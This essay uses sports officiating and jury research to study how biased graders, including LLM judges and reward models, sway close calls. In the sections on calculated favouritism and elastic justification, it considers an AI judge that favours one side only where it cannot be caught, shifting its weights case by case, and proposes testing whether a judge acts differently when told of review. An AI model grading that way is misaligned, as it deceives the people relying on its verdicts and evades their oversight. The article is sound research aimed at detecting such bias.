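# Biased graders and close calls: what sports officiating shows, and what it implies for AI graders

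## What makes a decision close, and why study referees to learn about AI graders?

A grader is any person or AI system whose verdict decides between candidates or sides. Referees, umpires and sports judges are graders, and so are the large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) that developers now use to score answers or pick the better of two. Some graders favour one side for reasons that have nothing to do with merit. This bias can change a verdict with little risk of detection when the case is close, because the wrong verdict is then hard to tell from the right one. Sports officials make many recorded decisions, and cameras check a good share of them, so researchers can use their records to study when favouritism appears and how large it is.

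A pitch from the 2026 baseball season shows how close a call can be. If the batter does not swing, the home-plate umpire must call the pitch a strike when it passes through the strike zone and a ball when it misses. Since 2026, Major League Baseball (MLB) has let the batter, pitcher or catcher appeal that call to the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS), which uses Hawk-Eye cameras to track the ball and compute where it passed. The *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, defines the zone as 17 inches wide and running from 27% to 53.5% of the player's measured height. Kyle Freeland of the Colorado Rockies threw a pitch to Vladimir Guerrero Jr. of the Toronto Blue Jays that appeared to clip the outside of that zone. According to Rox Pile's *ABS challenge system shocks Rockies with surprising outcome vs Blue Jays*, the system measured it as off the plate by less than a tenth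 of an inch. A baseball is almost three inches across. An umpire with a slight preference for either team could have favored that team on this pitch, and without the cameras nobody could have shown the call to be wrong.

Something similar can happen to an LLM judge, a large language model used as a grader. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 compared two answers to an open-ended question, one from the older model GPT-3.5 and one from a small open model, Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's answer as more detailed and better when it came first in the prompt, but chose Vicuna's when the order was swapped. An LLM judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt is usually called position bias. GPT-4 must have judged the two answers close enough in quality for their order to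 determine its choice.

The favoured side is the team, athlete or answer that a biased grader leans towards for reasons other than merit. The quality gap, d, is how much better the favoured side is than the other side on the merits, and it is negative when the favoured side is worse. The bias size, b, is how much the grader in effect adds to the favoured side's merit before deciding.

An umpire who favours home batters might in effect move the edge of the zone half an inch inwards for them, so b is half an inch. A pitch that catches the zone by a tenth of an inch should be a strike, so d is minus a tenth of an inch from the batter's side, but this umpire calls it a ball. A pitch three inches inside the zone is still called a strike. The call on the closer pitch is a flip, meaning a verdict that would have gone the other way if the same grader had been unbiased. A flip need not be an error,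 because an unbiased umpire also misjudges some pitches, and a bias sometimes cancels an honest mistake and produces the right call. The number of wrong calls is therefore related to bias but does not measure it.

Discretion is the range of verdicts a grader can give that no one can show to be wrong. It depends on the rule and on who can check the verdict, as well as on the merits. *Referee Bias* (Dohmen and Sauermann, 2015), a survey of research on football and other sports, gives the example of stoppage time, the minutes a football referee adds for interruptions. The laws of the game leave the amount to the referee, and hardly anyone in the stadium has kept track of the many small delays that make up the right total. An LLM judge often has at least as much discretion. One prompt reproduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists helpfulness, accuracy, relevance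 and level of detail as factors to weigh, but doesn't specify how much each should count. A judge has far less discretion when it grades a mathematics answer against a reference solution.

### Close calls and close contests

"Close" can describe a call or a contest. A call is close when the evidence barely separates the right verdict from the wrong one. A contest is close when it is so tight that a single call can decide the winner. The two often occur together, which is probably why they are easy to confuse.

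On 24 October 2026, Game 2 of the World Series ended on a checked swing, one the batter starts and tries to stop. The Milwaukee Brewers led the Tampa Bay Rays 5–4, the Rays had a runner on third base, and one more strike on Yandy Díaz would end the game. The umpires ruled that Díaz had swung. FanSided's *Yandy Diaz's game-ending check swing is a launching point* (2026) found the replay exceptionally hard to read, and the Rays could not appeal because ABS in the major leagues does not cover checked swings. The call was hard partly because of the rule. Blum (2026), in *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?*, describes the definition of a checked swing as ambiguous even to expert fans. Some minor leagues use a more precise definition, which requires the bat to reach a 45-degree angle, and FanSided thinks Díaz probably did not swing by that standard. The same replay can therefore show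 a close call under one rule and a fairly clear one under another.

A tight game can also depend on a call that nobody seriously doubts. On 30 July 2026, the Athletics trailed the Boston Red Sox 5–4 with one out in the bottom of the ninth and last scheduled inning when their pinch-hitter, Colby Thomas, made an ABS challenge. *Colby Thomas' ABS challenge goes horribly wrong, leaves opponents laughing* (Benton, 2026) reports that it went so badly that the other team laughed. The pitch to Guerrero was the reverse case. The call could hardly have been closer, but it made no difference because Guerrero grounded out two pitches later.

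| | The result may hang on the call | The result does not hang on the call |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is ambiguous | Díaz's checked swing, with the World Series game at 5–4 | The pitch to Guerrero, less than 0.1 inch off the plate, in an at-bat that ended in an out anyway |
| The evidence is clear | Thomas's failed challenge, at 5–4 in the ninth inning | A pitch a foot wide of the plate with one team ten runs ahead (an invented example) |

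The two kinds of closeness give referees different reasons for favouritism, because a favour is worth more in a tight contest and is harder to prove when the call is ambiguous. Dohmen and Sauermann weigh these reasons against each other when they compare stoppage time with penalty kicks. A penalty decision concerns one specific event that everyone has watched, so the referee has reason to be careful. But a penalty is also worth much more to the crowd, so the pressure is greater. Which effect is stronger has to be settled with data.

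Studies differ in which kind of closeness they measure. Studies of stoppage time typically look at matches with a one-goal margin, so they measure how close the contest is, though added time is also hard for outsiders to check. Studies of penalties can measure how close the call is by having experts review the video afterwards and rate each decision as clear or disputable. For balls and strikes, the natural measure of a close call is the pitch's distance from the edge of the zone. A finding that referees favour the home side more in one-goal matches therefore does not by itself show that they reserve this favouritism for ambiguous decisions.

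With AI graders, the total over many comparisons usually decides the contest. If two models split 1,000 comparisons 501 to 499, the contest is very close, and flipping two of the leader's wins would reverse the ranking, even if every comparison was easy to judge. If the score is 900 to 100, fifty of the comparisons may be near-ties, where the quality gap is small relative to the grader's own error, but a bias that settled all fifty would not change the ranking. When verdicts are used for training, each one affects what the next model learns, and there is no final score that could make a flipped verdict harmless.

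### Where AI graders work

The most visible job of AI graders is scoring benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Zheng and colleagues built MT-bench, a benchmark of 80 open-ended questions in areas such as writing, reasoning and coding. Most of these questions have no single correct answer that a simple program could check, and human graders are slow and expensive. An LLM judge can compare two answers, score a single answer, or grade against a reference solution. Comparing pairs becomes laborious with many models because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Scoring answers separately may miss small differences between them.

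AI graders also choose among outputs. In best-of-N selection, a system writes several answers to one request and keeps the one with the highest score. Near-ties are common. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used only about 20 distinct scores and gave identical scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, so the choice between those answers was effectively random. Even a slight bias in the judge could have decided many of these choices.

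The third job is supplying the preference signal in training. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models, like LLM judges, tend to favour longer responses. This bias distorts rankings when it occurs in a benchmark, but in training it can also make the language model habitually write more than its readers need.

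Some researchers who use LLM judges guard against these problems. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 both wrote the answers and graded them, so the grades could reflect self-preference, an LLM judge's tendency to favor its own answers more than their quality warrants. The researchers compared only answers that GPT-5.1 had written, under different set-ups, so that this tendency could not help either side. They ran each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer twice. They also had a model from another company regrade a sample of 50 queries. Such precautions require extra calls to a model, and not everybody takes them. People use LLM judges largely because they are cheap and can grade many answers. A table in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) rates them ahead of human graders on scale, cost and speed, but behind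 them on awareness of bias.

### What referees can and cannot stand in for

Sport gives researchers many decisions, most of them on record, by graders whose job is to be impartial. Dohmen and Sauermann add that outsiders can often assess whether a decision was correct, and that the officials' incentives are known and vary between leagues and over time. Circumstances sometimes vary in useful ways too, as when Italian football shut spectators out of many matches in the 2006/07 season after hooligan violence. This let researchers compare refereeing with and without a crowd. Leagues also tend to rotate officials with little regard for whom they might favour, so a team meets many officials more or less by chance. If the calls a team gets change with the official, its style of play is unlikely to be the reason. The assignment is only nearly random, because organisers of international events, for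 example, often pick judges to avoid national favouritism.

The other advantage is that cameras provide an independent record of the truth. Communications of the ACM reports that 23 of the top 25 sports leagues and federations use Hawk-Eye, a figure that comes from the company itself. The record has limits for close calls, however. ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026) counted 42 challenges decided by less than half an inch in the first four days of ABS, and a dozen on pitches within the system's stated margin of error. Outright faults seem rare but do occur. Associated Press' *Athletics get wrong end of an apparent ABS mistake against the Yankees* describes a pitch that the system confirmed as a strike, although the replay showed it missing the zone by a little under an inch.

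Appeals are a poor sample of an official's calls because players choose what to appeal. At one point in the 2026 season, the Baseball Savant dashboard listed 1,228 challenges, of which 630 succeeded. That 51% success rate doesn't measure how often umpires err, and it leaves out mistakes that players didn't challenge. In June 2026, the Arizona catcher Gabriel Moreno did not challenge a pitch that should have struck out Junior Caminero of the Rays, and Caminero hit the next one for a three-run home run (Arizona Daily Star, 2026). Studies that measure every pitch avoid this problem.

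Referees differ from AI graders in ways that limit which findings carry over. A referee works in front of a crowd, wants to be appointed again and sees each event once, from one angle. The crowd can sway a referee who wants its approval, but it can also affect what the referee perceives, since a roar from the stands may register as evidence of a foul. An LLM judge has no crowd or career, so if its verdicts lean one way in close cases, the cause has to be its training or the prompt.

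A league also employs many referees, whose biases vary and may partly cancel out, while a developer can run a million copies of one LLM judge that all share the same bias, so collecting more verdicts does not reduce it. But AI graders allow experiments that are impossible in sport. Swapping two answers and asking again takes seconds, whereas nobody can throw Guerrero the same pitch again with the teams' shirts exchanged. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses pairs of answers with the same substance, one of which has citation-like material added. The right verdict on such a pair is a tie, so any preference reveals an effect of presentation.

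AI graders mostly lack an equivalent of Hawk-Eye, an independent check on whether a call was right. Answers to open-ended questions are usually judged against human opinion, and Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed with one another only about 80% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-4 agreed with them. Sport is therefore better for learning whether officials' favouritism is concentrated in close calls, though AI systems make it easier to vary one thing at a time.

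The claim that biased graders use their discretion mainly on close calls can mean two things. It can mean that a small, constant bias changes only the verdicts that were already close. It can also mean that graders favor one side more when they know nobody can catch them, which would be a fact about their motives or training. Both may produce the same pattern of changed verdicts, but the remedies differ.

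If the claim holds in either form, anyone who relies on an AI grader faces three practical questions. How many outcomes can a bias change if it operates only through near-ties? How many cases must someone inspect to detect the bias, given that each flipped verdict looks defensible on its own? And which rules leave less room for bias, given that declaring a tie, asking twice and bringing in a second grader each have drawbacks?

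## Why would a bias show itself mostly in close cases?

Three kinds of grader would show most of their favouritism in close cases. One has the same bias in every case, one relies on its expectations when the evidence is unclear, and one cheats only when nobody could prove it. They differ in what makes their favouritism grow or shrink.

### A constant bias

Suppose a grader has to choose between a favoured side and its rival. Let d be the favoured side's quality minus its rival's. The grader adds a constant bias b and a random error of judgement e, and picks the favoured side when d + b + e is above zero. Assume that e is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation t.

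The favoured side wins when e is greater than −(d + b). Because the bell curve is symmetric, this is as likely as e being less than d + b. The probability is therefore Φ((d + b)/t), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Without the bias it would be Φ(d/t), so the bias raises the favoured side's chance of winning by

Φ((d + b)/t) − Φ(d/t).

The table works this out for a bias one-fifth the size of the grader's standard error, b = 0.2t.

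| Quality gap (d) | Favoured side wins, unbiased grader | Favoured side wins, biased grader | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2t | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| −t | 15.9% | 21.2% | 5.3 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 |
| t | 84.1% | 88.5% | 4.4 |
| 2t | 97.7% | 98.6% | 0.9 |

The bias is the same in every row, but it adds about nine times as many percentage points at d = 0 as at d = 2t. It changes a verdict only when d + e falls between −b and zero, which rarely happens when d is far from zero. Referees could therefore favour the home side by eight percentage points on disputable decisions and by one on clear ones without thinking about the risk or choosing when to be biased.

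The model is a version of signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies the theory to people who label online posts. Each labeller forms an impression of a post and reports it as breaking the rules if the impression exceeds a threshold. In the model, adding b to one side's merit is the same as lowering that side's threshold by b. The theory separates the threshold from sensitivity, which is how well the grader can tell cases apart and depends here on t, so a grader can be very perceptive and still biased.

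### Expectations fill in for weak evidence

A grader who cares only about being right should also lean in close cases. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a verdict is right, given the evidence, equal the odds before seeing the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the verdict is right divided by its probability if the verdict is wrong.

Suppose an umpire expects three out of four pitches in some situation to be strikes, so the odds start at 3 to 1 in favor of a strike. If what the umpire sees is 20 times as likely to come from a ball as from a strike, the odds become 3 to 20, and the umpire should call a ball. If it is only twice as likely to come from a ball, the odds become 3 to 2, and the umpire should call a strike even though the pitch looked slightly more like a ball. The same expectation changed only the second call, where the evidence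 was closer.

The same rule shows how large the lean should be. Let the grader expect quality gaps to average m, with standard deviation s, and let it see x = d + e. Its best estimate of the gap is

(s²x + t²m) / (s² + t²).

As t grows, the grader gives more weight to its expectation m. The estimate is positive when x is greater than −mt²/s², so the grader behaves as if it had a bias of b = mt²/s². With m = 0.5 and s = 1, b is 0.125 when t is 0.5 and 2 when t is 2. Making the evidence four times as noisy multiplies this bias by sixteen, while a constant bias would not change.

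Molyneux (2016), in *Umpires aren't compassionate; they're Bayesian*, uses this reasoning to explain why umpires' strike zone changes with the count of balls and strikes. Similarly, Etan Green, a researcher on expert decisions, told Knowledge at Wharton that employers who cannot tell from a CV and an interview who is best may rely on factors they are not supposed to use. Economists call this statistical discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) contrasts it with taste-based discrimination, in which the decision-maker holds one group to a different standard even when the estimated probabilities are the same. Statistical discrimination is motivated by accuracy, but it can still be unfair and break the grader's instructions.

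*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) points out that the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as on the prior probability. A juror who thinks it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one should demand more evidence before convicting. An uneven threshold is therefore not always a sign of favouritism.

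### Favouritism that depends on the risk

A calculating grader knows, or thinks it knows, that the favoured side deserves to lose, and weighs up whether to help it anyway. Let B be the benefit of the wrong verdict, C the penalty if someone shows it to be wrong, and q the probability that anyone checks. Let p be the probability that a check would prove the error. The grader gives the wrong verdict when

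B > q × p × C, or equivalently when p < B/(qC).

A wrong verdict is easier to prove the further behind the favoured side is, so p rises with the size of the gap. This confines the favouritism to a band near d = 0. If a grader always helps the same side, the band lies just below zero, because above zero that side deserves the verdict anyway. A referee willing to help either team would have a band on both sides of zero.

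Some invented numbers for an umpire show how the band moves. Suppose p rises steadily from zero at the edge of the strike zone to 100% at two inches from it. With B = 1, C = 10 and half of all calls checked, the umpire cheats when p is below 20%, or within 0.4 inches of the edge. If the benefit doubles, the band widens to 0.8 inches. If instead someone checks every call, it narrows to 0.2 inches. In a big game the benefit and the penalty may both double, which leaves the band at 0.4 inches. If B exceeds qC, the umpire will cheat however obvious the error is.

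Auferoth, Cohen and Neeman (2020) make a similar argument about German football in *Judging Under Public Pressure*. They expect referees to resist the crowd when television replays would expose a mistake, and to give in more easily on matters of judgement. They found a home bias in yellow cards, which are cautions for misconduct, but none in errors over goals and penalty kicks. As with stoppage time and penalties, though, the decisions that are easier to check also have higher stakes.

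The calculating grader sees only d + e and picks the favoured side whenever that sum is above a cut-off, which lies below zero by the width of the band. This is the constant-bias rule with the width of the band in place of b, although the motive is different. The expectation-based grader also uses a cut-off. As long as conditions stay the same, all three graders can produce exactly the percentages in the table above. Collecting more verdicts under those conditions would not help to tell them apart, so researchers have to compare verdicts from different conditions.

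### How to tell the explanations apart

| | Evidence becomes harder to read | More checking, same evidence | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | b stays the same | b stays the same | Usually falls slightly |
| Reliance on expectations | b grows | b stays the same | Rises if the expectations are right |
| Calculated favouritism | b grows if errors become harder to prove | b shrinks | Usually falls |

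All of these comparisons require measuring b on the scale of merit, because the same b changes the percentages by different amounts at different quality gaps. In baseball, that scale is inches. Researchers can find the location at which an umpire calls strikes half the time and measure how far it moves when the other team is batting. Where nobody can measure merit directly, researchers can convert percentages with the inverse of Φ. In the table, the rises from 50.0% to 57.9% and from 97.7% to 98.6% both convert to a shift of 0.2. This shift is b/t, so comparing bias under clear and murky evidence also requires an estimate of t.

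Research on police searches ran into a similar problem. The outcome test, a traditional method, compares how often searches of two groups find contraband. A lower hit rate is taken to mean that officers searched that group on weaker evidence. But hit rates can differ even when officers apply the same threshold to both groups. Suppose they search every driver who seems at least 10% likely to carry contraband. If the suspicious drivers in one group are all 80% likely to carry it and those in the other 40%, the hit rates will be 80% and 40%. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) therefore estimates the thresholds themselves. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) drops the assumption that all decision-makers share one sharp threshold, an assumption that would poorly describe a league with many referees.

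Whether expectations count as bias also depends on the scale. An officer's threshold is a probability of guilt, which already reflects the officer's expectations, so they don't count as bias. If an umpire's threshold were measured in inches, it would shift with the umpire's expectations, and that shift would count as bias.

To test whether a bias is calculated, researchers need scrutiny to vary while the evidence stays equally hard to read. Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011), in *Strike Three*, found that baseball umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers of a different race or ethnicity, mainly where there was little scrutiny. An earlier version, Parsons and Sulaeman's *Strike Three*, lists three low-scrutiny conditions: ballparks without computerised monitoring, poorly attended games, and pitches that could not end the batter's turn. The monitoring comparison is the cleanest, since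 a camera does not make a pitch easier for the umpire to see. Pitches that cannot end a turn get less scrutiny but also have lower stakes, which alone should reduce the temptation to make a biased call.

The result is less secure than the design. *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, a re-examination, discusses how findings can differ with the data set, the statistical specification, the period and the way researchers classify race. Scrutiny might also make umpires concentrate harder, which would lower t and shrink a lean based on expectations without any calculation by the umpires. An experimenter can run the test on an LLM judge by keeping two answers fixed and changing only whether the prompt mentions a later review.

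Accuracy helps show whether an umpire is relying on expectations. If three-quarters of the pitches the umpire cannot read are strikes, calling them all strikes will be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. But a constant bias towards a side that usually deserves to win would also raise accuracy, so it also helps to check whether the lean changes when the odds do.

Favouritism is hard to detect from a fall in accuracy, because some of the verdicts it flips were honest mistakes and become correct. If quality gaps follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation t, a bias of 0.2t flips 5.6% of the verdicts but lowers accuracy only from 75.0% to 74.7%.

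### The liberation hypothesis

One explanation for this pattern comes from research on juries. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked more than 500 American judges about over 3,000 criminal trials. The judges reported how the jury had decided, how they would have decided themselves, and why they thought the two differed. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient than the judge. Kalven and Zeisel proposed that close evidence frees jurors to follow their feelings about the defendant or the law, "liberating" the jury "from the discipline of the evidence" (quoted in Farrell and Givelber, 2010, *Liberation Reconsidered*). This became known as the liberation hypothesis.

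Kalven and Zeisel did not mean calculated favouritism. In another passage, quoted in *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions* (Reskin and Visher, 1986), they wrote that the jury gives in to sentiment while apparently resolving doubts about the evidence, rather than by consciously going against the law. A juror whose sympathy is worth a constant b would fit that description. However, Kalven and Zeisel's evidence about motives was weak because it came from judges guessing what jurors had been thinking.

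Reskin and Visher interviewed 331 jurors from 38 sexual assault trials in Indianapolis. They counted four kinds of hard evidence (a recovered weapon, an injury, an eyewitness and other physical evidence) and called a case weak if the prosecution had at most one of them. Jurors rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 4. In the 15 weak cases, having a job lowered a defendant's rating by almost a point, and a juror's low opinion of the victim's moral character lowered it by about 0.7. In the 23 strong cases, neither had a significant effect. A belief that the victim had been careless had about the same effect in weak and strong cases.

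A constant bias could produce part of this contrast. Juries convicted in 91% of the strong cases and 53% of the weak ones, so sympathy had much less room to change the verdict in a strong case. Under the threshold model, the same small bias would change the conviction rate roughly two-fifths as much in strong cases as in weak ones. The effect of employment fell further than that, almost to zero. But employment is a fact about the defendant, and the weak cases included only about 15 defendants, so much of the difference may be due to chance.

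Dennis Devine and colleagues later tested the hypothesis on nearly 200 trials, using judges' and lawyers' ratings of the evidence. *The Liberating Properties of Weaker Evidence* (2023), a summary for trial lawyers, reports that three influences from outside the evidence correlated strongly with verdicts when the prosecution's case was of moderate strength: the seriousness of the charge, publicity before the trial and the complexity of the case. According to Farrell and Givelber, the defendant's race and attractiveness had no measurable effect at any strength of evidence. These results support the idea that outside factors influence verdicts when the evidence is ambiguous, but not the idea that the influence comes from sympathy.

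Farrell and Givelber's test went against the hypothesis. They used questionnaires from judges and jurors in 289 felony trials in four urban courts in 2000 and 2001. Juries acquitted 53% of the time when they rated a case as close and 8% when they rated it as clear. Yet in the close cases, neither jurors' view of the law's fairness nor their sympathy for the defendant predicted an acquittal that the judge would have opposed. The best predictor was the absence of a criminal record. Farrell and Givelber conclude that jurors weigh the evidence differently from judges rather than deciding by sentiment. Jurors who take a clean record as a sign of innocence may be relying on a prior expectation.

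Their figures look different when the judge decides which cases were close. A belief that the law was unfair then predicted acquittals the judge disagreed with in close cases, while the association in clear cases was not significant at conventional levels. But the two coefficients were nearly identical, at 0.70 and 0.65. They are in log-odds, a scale that behaves much like the merit scale, so a constant bias would produce roughly equal coefficients. The margins of error are wide enough to allow other patterns.

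The study also shows why someone other than the grader should rate how close a case is. Jurors filled in their questionnaires after the verdict, and Farrell and Givelber accept that sympathy may have led some jurors to see the case as close. Sorting cases by those ratings could then hide the influence the researchers were looking for.

### Elastic justification

*Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) presents a similar idea about judgement in general. People sometimes want to consider a factor they know they should ignore. Hsee proposed that such a factor influences them more when the factors they think they should consider are ambiguous, or "elastic". Two studies in different settings showed this effect.

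Hsee suggested that people may be justifying the decision to themselves. This would look like calculated favouritism, with a bad conscience as the penalty. Because people are always subject to their own scrutiny, adding an outside inspector might change little, but making the evidence less ambiguous should reduce the bias. A study that varied only outside scrutiny could therefore miss this kind of favouritism.

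*Stretching the Truth* describes four later experiments on how people report uncertain information that only they hold. Self-interest influenced the reports, but the vagueness of the information limited how far people stretched them, and what people stood to gain or lose by misreporting did not fully explain that limit. If nobody else could see the information, someone who only weighed the risk of exposure would have no reason to stay within what it could support.

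*Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) models the idea formally. A decision-maker has a true preference and a set of other preferences that it considers acceptable to act on. It chooses the option it truly likes most from those that are best under at least one acceptable preference. The acceptable preference that justifies the choice can change from one decision to the next.

The model fits an LLM judge whose prompt leaves the weights of accuracy and detail open. Suppose one answer scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for detail, and another scores 5 and 8. Although the answers are far apart on both criteria, the judge can defend either choice by giving more weight to the criterion on which that answer scores higher. If one answer were better on both, no weighting would justify choosing the other. A judge that exploits this freedom may change the weights from case to case to suit the answer it favours.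 Each verdict would be defensible on its own, even though no single set of weights would explain them all.

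## Do football referees favour the home side mainly when the call can be defended?

### Added time in close matches

Stoppage time, or added time, is among the decisions over which officials have the most discretion. According to Chicago Booth's *Are You Blind, Ref?*, even many referees do not keep track of how long play was stopped. A referee who wants to help a team can add extra minutes when it needs a goal and end play early when it is ahead.

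*Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) looked for home bias in two seasons of the Spanish first division, 1994/95 and 1998/99. Referees added about 110 seconds more stoppage time when the home team was one goal behind after 90 minutes than when it was one goal ahead. They showed no such bias in matches that were not close. The gap was larger when the crowd was bigger, but smaller when the crowd filled more of the stadium, which probably meant that more spectators supported the visitors.

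Between the two seasons, a win became worth three points instead of two, and the bias grew. A draw was still worth one point, so a leading team that conceded a late equaliser now lost two points instead of one, while the trailing team still gained only one. The change mainly made ending a match early more valuable when the home team was ahead. But with only two seasons to compare, anything else that changed in Spanish refereeing over those years could also have contributed.

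A referee has as much discretion over added time at 4–0 as at 1–0, and bias would be no easier to detect, but at 4–0 the extra minutes are very unlikely to change the result. The bias in the Spanish study therefore varied with how much the added time mattered, and the study can't show whether referees are less biased when an error would be obvious.

Dohmen (2008), in *The Influence of Social Forces*, found the same kind of favouritism in the Bundesliga, Germany's top division, but much less of it. An earlier version, Dohmen (2005), *Social Pressure Influences Decisions of Individuals*, puts the gap at about 20 seconds across 3,519 matches between 1992 and 2004. Dohmen could account for how often players needed treatment on the field, one of the main legitimate reasons for adding time. He found no sign that German referees cut matches short when the home team led.

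The gap is smaller still in Békés, Borza and Fleck (2024), *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure*, which covers 18,118 matches in the top divisions of England, Spain, Italy, Germany and France from 2011 to 2021. They used a log of every pass, foul and substitution to estimate how long the ball had been out of play, and allowed for the possibility that referees let a losing team finish its attack. In matches with a one-goal margin, referees added 13 seconds more when the home team was losing than when it was winning. In an average second half the ball was out of play for about 21 minutes, so nobody could show that a particular referee had been 13 seconds too generous.

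*Objective calls under the spotlight* (2026) reports that World Cup referees add more time in the second half when the score is close, so a close score may affect added time even when neither team is at home. That is a good reason to compare one-goal deficits with one-goal leads, as these three studies did, rather than close matches with one-sided ones.

### Yellow cards against goals and penalties

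In *Judging Under Public Pressure* (final version 2024), Cohen, Neeman and Auferoth tested more directly whether referees keep their favouritism for decisions they can defend. They compared yellow cards, which are matters of judgement, with errors over goals and penalties, which replays expose. The figures here come from the 2021 version, which covers Germany's top two divisions from 2009 to the middle of the 2020/21 season.

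The record of errors comes from wahretabelle.de, a website that works out what each result would have been without refereeing mistakes. Users submit disputed scenes, and a panel of experienced contributors who support different clubs votes on them. The panel, which had seventeen members in March 2021, records only mistakes that affected the final score, such as allowing a goal after missing a handball or failing to give a penalty.

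Cohen and colleagues could also compare three periods. In 2017 the first division introduced the video assistant referee (VAR), an official who reviews certain decisions on video, and the second division followed in 2019. From March 2020 the pandemic left stadiums empty or nearly empty. The table shows averages per match, counting a red card as two yellows.

| | Before VAR | VAR, with crowds | VAR, few or no spectators |
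|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 4,274 | 1,062 | 395 |
| Yellow cards for visitors | 2.15 | 2.06 | 2.23 |
| Yellow cards for home team | 1.77 | 1.73 | 2.17 |
| Errors against visitors | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Errors against home team | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Goals by visitors | 1.24 | 1.34 | 1.45 |
| Goals by home team | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.58 |

Before VAR, home teams received 18% fewer yellow cards than visitors, while errors over goals and penalties hurt both sides almost equally. VAR reduced total errors by about 40%. VAR officials do not review yellow cards, and the gap in cards hardly changed. When teams played without crowds, the gap almost disappeared, mostly because home teams received more cards.

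Referees who favour the home team only where nobody can prove it would produce this pattern. However, errors are rare, so the finding of no bias in errors is less precise than the finding of bias in cards. In the matches that mattered most to the home team, referees made fewer errors against it than against the visitors, and the difference was about 12% of the average number of errors per team. That difference could be due to chance or to a real bias somewhat smaller than the one in cards.

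### After a mistake against the home team

An obvious mistake against the home team angers most of the stadium, since about nine in ten spectators support that team. Cohen and colleagues expected referees to compensate through the cards they gave. They compared the cards each team received before and after the referee's first error, adjusting for the length of each period. As a baseline, they used matches without errors, split at half-time.

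Before VAR, cards shifted in the home team's favour by 0.30 per 45 minutes after an error against it, at a time when teams averaged about one card per half. No similar shift followed errors against the visitors. The shift towards the home team appeared when the score was level at the time of the error, and in matches that mattered to at least one team. There were too few errors at other scores to rule out an effect of the same size there.

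About half of the shift comes from before the error against the home team, when that team was receiving more cards, relative to the visitors, than home teams usually do. That half would appear even if the referee had been unusually hard on the home team by chance and then went back to normal, without trying to make up for anything. The other half comes from after the error, when the home team received unusually few cards relative to the visitors.

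Cohen and colleagues also discuss a different explanation. A home team that falls behind because of a refereeing mistake attacks more, so the visitors defend more and commit more fouls. The researchers find this less plausible because they did not detect the effect in matches without crowds. But only 64 of those matches had a recorded refereeing error, which is too few to establish that the effect was absent.

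Referees did not compensate with further errors over goals and penalties. Before VAR, when an error against the home team was followed by a second error in the same match, the second went against the visitors 54% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The split after an error against the visitors was also consistent with chance. If referees do try to make amends, they seem to do it with cards.

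### Do yellow cards measure the referee or the players?

Visiting teams may get more yellow cards because they commit more fouls that deserve one, so the gap in cards doesn't show bias by itself. Békés and colleagues consider this the main weakness of studies based on cards. Comparing matches with and without spectators doesn't fully solve the problem, because players also react to crowds. In Germany, the home team's lead in goals shrank from 0.34 to 0.13 per match when stadiums were closed to spectators. If home teams were attacking less, visitors would have had less reason to foul them, and the gap in cards would have narrowed even with neutral referees.

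*Favoritism and referee bias in European soccer* (Buraimo, Simmons and Maciaszczyk, 2012) used minute-by-minute data from the Spanish league and the Champions League, Europe's main club competition, to compare teams at the same stage of a match and at the same score. It still found a bias in favour of home teams. But two teams can play differently at the same score, so the comparison does not fully separate the referee's bias from differences in play.

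An experiment avoids the problem. As Dohmen describes it, Nevill, Balmer and Williams showed qualified referees video of tackles from an English match and asked them whether each one was a foul. Referees who heard the crowd called 15.5% fewer fouls against the home team than those who watched in silence. Both groups saw the same tackles, so the difference must have come from the referees.

The referees in this experiment had no crowd to please, because the match was over and the noise was a recording. So they could hardly have been weighing the crowd's approval against the risk of being caught favouring the home side. More likely, the noise affected how they saw the tackle or how sure they felt about it. Dohmen suggests that something similar happens in stadiums, where a referee has to decide quickly and picks up cues from the surroundings.

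Refereeing therefore probably explains at least part of the card gap. It is unclear how much, because a referee watching clips has less information than one on the field and may rely more on crowd noise.

### Errors that a replay can prove

Two other German studies found favouritism in decisions over goals and penalties. Dohmen used verdicts from a company that reviewed these decisions on video and labelled them correct, disputable or wrong. Referees gave home teams more goals and penalties that the reviewers considered disputable or wrong. They also made more mistakes in stadiums where no running track separated the crowd from the field.

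Bose, Feess and Mueller (2022), in *Favoritism towards High-Status Clubs*, studied the Bundesliga from 2000/01 to 2012/13 with similar data. Observers reviewed every questionable decision on video and classed it as debatable if there was any doubt. Bose and colleagues could therefore look only at clear errors. They measured a club's status by its position in a table of all Bundesliga results since 1963. A club with lower status than its opponent was wrongly denied goals and penalties about 36% more often, a difference of two percentage points.

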